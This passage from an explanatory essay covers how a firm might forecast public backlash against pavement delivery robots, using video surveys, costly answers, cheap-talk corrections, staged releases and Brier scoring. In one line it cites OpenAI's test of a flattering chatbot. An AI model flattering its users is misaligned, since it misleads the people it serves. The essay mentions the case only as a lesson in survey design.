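| Social intelligence, robot that asked (out of 5) | 3.83 | 3.95 |
| Helping, silent robot | 3.37 out of 5 | 1 of 13 people |
| Helping, robot that asked | 4.38 out of 5 | 11 of 13 people |

The online figures for helping measure how strongly people agreed that they would have responded as the person in the video did. The videos correctly predicted which robot people would rate more highly and help more. But nobody could have predicted from a score of 3.37 that only one person in 13 would help the silent robot. The live group was small and much younger than the online one, so the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern fits other evidence that surveys predict judgments better than behaviour.

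*Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025) reports that changes in how a robot arm moved affected people's impressions more in person than on video. This is a problem when using video surveys to predict how pedestrians will react to a robot beside them. It matters less for predicting national opinion, since most people who judge the robot will only see it on a screen.

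### Making an answer cost something

Ticking "completely unacceptable" takes no effort, so survey answers can't easily distinguish residents who would fight delivery robots from those who would soon forget about them. Asking respondents to make a small sacrifice for their view might separate the two groups. The firm could pay every respondent a $2 bonus and let them give it to a group that campaigns for clear pavements. It could invite them to sign a petition to the council with their name and postcode. Or it could offer them a free meal and let them choose between delivery by robot and by a slower human courier.

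To learn whether hiding an accident would provoke people, the firm would compare the share who signed after reading that the accident was hidden with the share who signed after reading that it was disclosed. Suppose the firm expects 8% and 5%. For a percentage, the variance in the sample-size formula is p × (1 − p), where p is the average of the two shares, here 0.065. The firm would need 16 × 0.065 × 0.935 ÷ 0.03², or about 1,080 people in each group.

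The petition has to be real, because a fake one would deceive people, and signing it would commit them to nothing. But with a real petition the firm would be collecting signatures against itself, so it may prefer the donation. Neither signing nor donating is a perfect substitute for a complaint. Someone may refuse to donate because they need the $2, and someone who signs a petition put in front of them might never have looked for one.

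Economists often need to value things that nobody sells, such as a clean river, so they ask people what they would pay. For decades, they have also run experiments that compare these answers with real payments. Reviews of these experiments give different estimates of how much people overstate. One found that the median ratio of stated to real payments was 1.35, while another put the average at about 3. Averages tend to be higher than medians because a few experiments found very large overstatements.

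One correction is *cheap talk*, a short script that tells respondents that people tend to exaggerate in such surveys and asks them to answer as if the choice were real. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019), a meta-analysis of 67 studies, found that it lowers stated values by about 20% on average. A cut of that size can correct a small exaggeration but not a large one. If people would really pay $10, it lowers a stated $13.50 to $10.80, but a stated $30 only to $24.

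Another correction is to ask respondents who say they would pay how certain they are, then count only the most certain ones as paying. Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, reports that certainty scales can bring stated amounts into line with actual cash contributions. But a firm with no record of real payments can't tell which certainty cut-off is right.

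A cheap talk script can also change answers about moral questions. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Do we say what we do?*, asked 651 Dutch people to choose between organ transplant policies that differed in deaths, patients' quality of life and the monthly cost of health insurance. Without the script, their choices implied they would pay €3.72 a month to save 100 lives. The script lowered this by €0.93, and by €1.33 when a follow-up question reinforced it. It did not significantly change the €21.09 they would pay for a better quality of life.

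No one paid anything in this study, so the lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate. The script may have led people to think they should name smaller amounts. Economists also have good reason to expect people to overstate when asked about money, but answers about moral choices have been wrong in both directions, as with the orphans' meals and the mice.

The firm should therefore apply these corrections to answers about what people will pay or do, but not to ratings of wrongness. A resident who says the blocked ramp is wrong isn't promising to pay or do anything, so they can't later fail to follow through.

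### Releasing in stages

If the firm releases the robots in a few districts first, it can ask people about real incidents instead of imagined ones. But a trial that surveys only customers would have the same weakness as OpenAI's test of its flattering chatbot. The firm also needs to survey people who share the pavement with the robots, by writing to every address on the routes and recruiting extra wheelchair users.

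Some evidence suggests that a person's role in a situation affects their judgment. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) showed people unavoidable accidents from the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Those who saw an accident as a pedestrian preferred the car to endanger its occupants rather than them, though this effect was weaker for self-driving cars than for human drivers. They showed no preference for saving themselves over other pedestrians. All the participants were only imagining the danger.

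To separate the effect of the robots from that of the news, the firm could choose the first districts at random and survey all districts before and after. Suppose bystanders' average acceptability falls from 3.8 to 3.6 where the robots operate, and from 3.8 to 3.3 elsewhere because of a widely reported accident in another city. A firm that looked only at its launch districts would think the robots had lowered opinion by 0.2 points. The comparison suggests that they raised it by 0.3:

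(3.6 − 3.8) − (3.3 − 3.8) = −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3

A trial can also show how ratings relate to complaints. If the firm asks the people it surveyed whether they later contacted the council, it can estimate the chance of a complaint at each point on the scale, which it could only guess before the launch. It would need many respondents because complaints are rare. People in later districts may also behave differently.

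Rare accidents are harder to detect. If a trial of n deliveries produces no injuries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of no injuries in the trial. Ten thousand deliveries without an injury are therefore compatible with a rate of 3 injuries per 10,000, which would mean 300 injuries a year at a million deliveries a year.

The firm also can't keep a trial private by limiting how many robots are on the street. Mark Chaney's collision happened in one city, but people everywhere watched the video.

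### Scoring the forecast

A manager should forecast backlash as a probability, such as 20%, and the firm should define backlash, because a forecast that "some backlash is possible" can be called right whatever happens. The definition might be a council vote to restrict the robots, or more than 200 complaints, within six months of launch. It should also state whether a draft moratorium like Glendale's counts.

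The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far a probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Each forecast is scored by squaring the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast of backlash scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if there is a backlash and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if there isn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts.

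The score rewards people for writing down what they really believe. The table shows what three forecasts would score on average if the true chance of backlash were 20%.

| Forecast | Backlash | No backlash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The honest forecast has the best score on average, but not in every set of launches. If each launch has a 20% chance of backlash, there is about a one in three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) that five launches produce none. A manager who always forecast 0% would then have a perfect score of 0, while one who forecast 20% would have 0.04.

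A firm needs to score its forecasts for many launches before it can trust its method. Suppose one launch in five leads to backlash, and the method correctly sorts launches into two equal groups, one with a 10% chance of backlash and the other with a 30% chance. Its average score would be 0.15, where lower is better, barely an improvement on the 0.16 from forecasting 20% every time. By a rough calculation using the usual statistical conventions, the firm would need about 470 launches to have a good chance of showing that the method was better.

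A much sharper method could be tested with fewer launches. If it correctly gave three quarters of launches a 5% chance of causing a scandal and the rest a 65% chance, its average score would be about 0.09. The firm would still need roughly 95 launches to show that the method works, and few firms launch that many products that could cause a scandal.

The firm can collect scores faster by forecasting its competitors' launches and by making several forecasts about each of its own, such as whether complaints will pass 200 and whether a national newspaper will cover the robots. Forecasts about the same launch tend to be right or wrong together, though, so ten of them provide much less evidence of accuracy than forecasts about ten separate launches. Until it has a long record, the firm can use the scores to spot gross overconfidence. For example, three backlashes in a row after forecasts of 2%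 would be very hard to attribute to bad luck.

### Incidents nobody described

None of these methods helps much with an incident that nobody thought of. Residents can't predict their neighbours' reaction to a robot going through a bus shelter if the survey mentions only ramps. A realistic video would make only the ramp incident more vivid, and a donation would measure only how strongly people feel about that incident. A staged release can reveal an unforeseen incident, but only if it happens during the trial.

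The firm can adjust its forecast to allow for incidents it hasn't thought of. It could ask someone who hasn't followed the industry to list what might go wrong with similar products, then compare the list with what set off past backlashes against them. Suppose the list includes the causes of six out of ten past backlashes. If the firm estimates from its surveys that the incidents on its own list carry a 12% chance of backlash, and that list is about as complete, the total chance is roughly 12% ÷ 0.6, or 20%. This would improve the forecast, but it wouldn't show the firm what to fix.

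The firm may also misjudge its own conduct. A company is unlikely to write a vignette in which its own employees mislead a regulator, as Cruise's employees did. An outsider could write that vignette, and the firm could test it along with the ramp.
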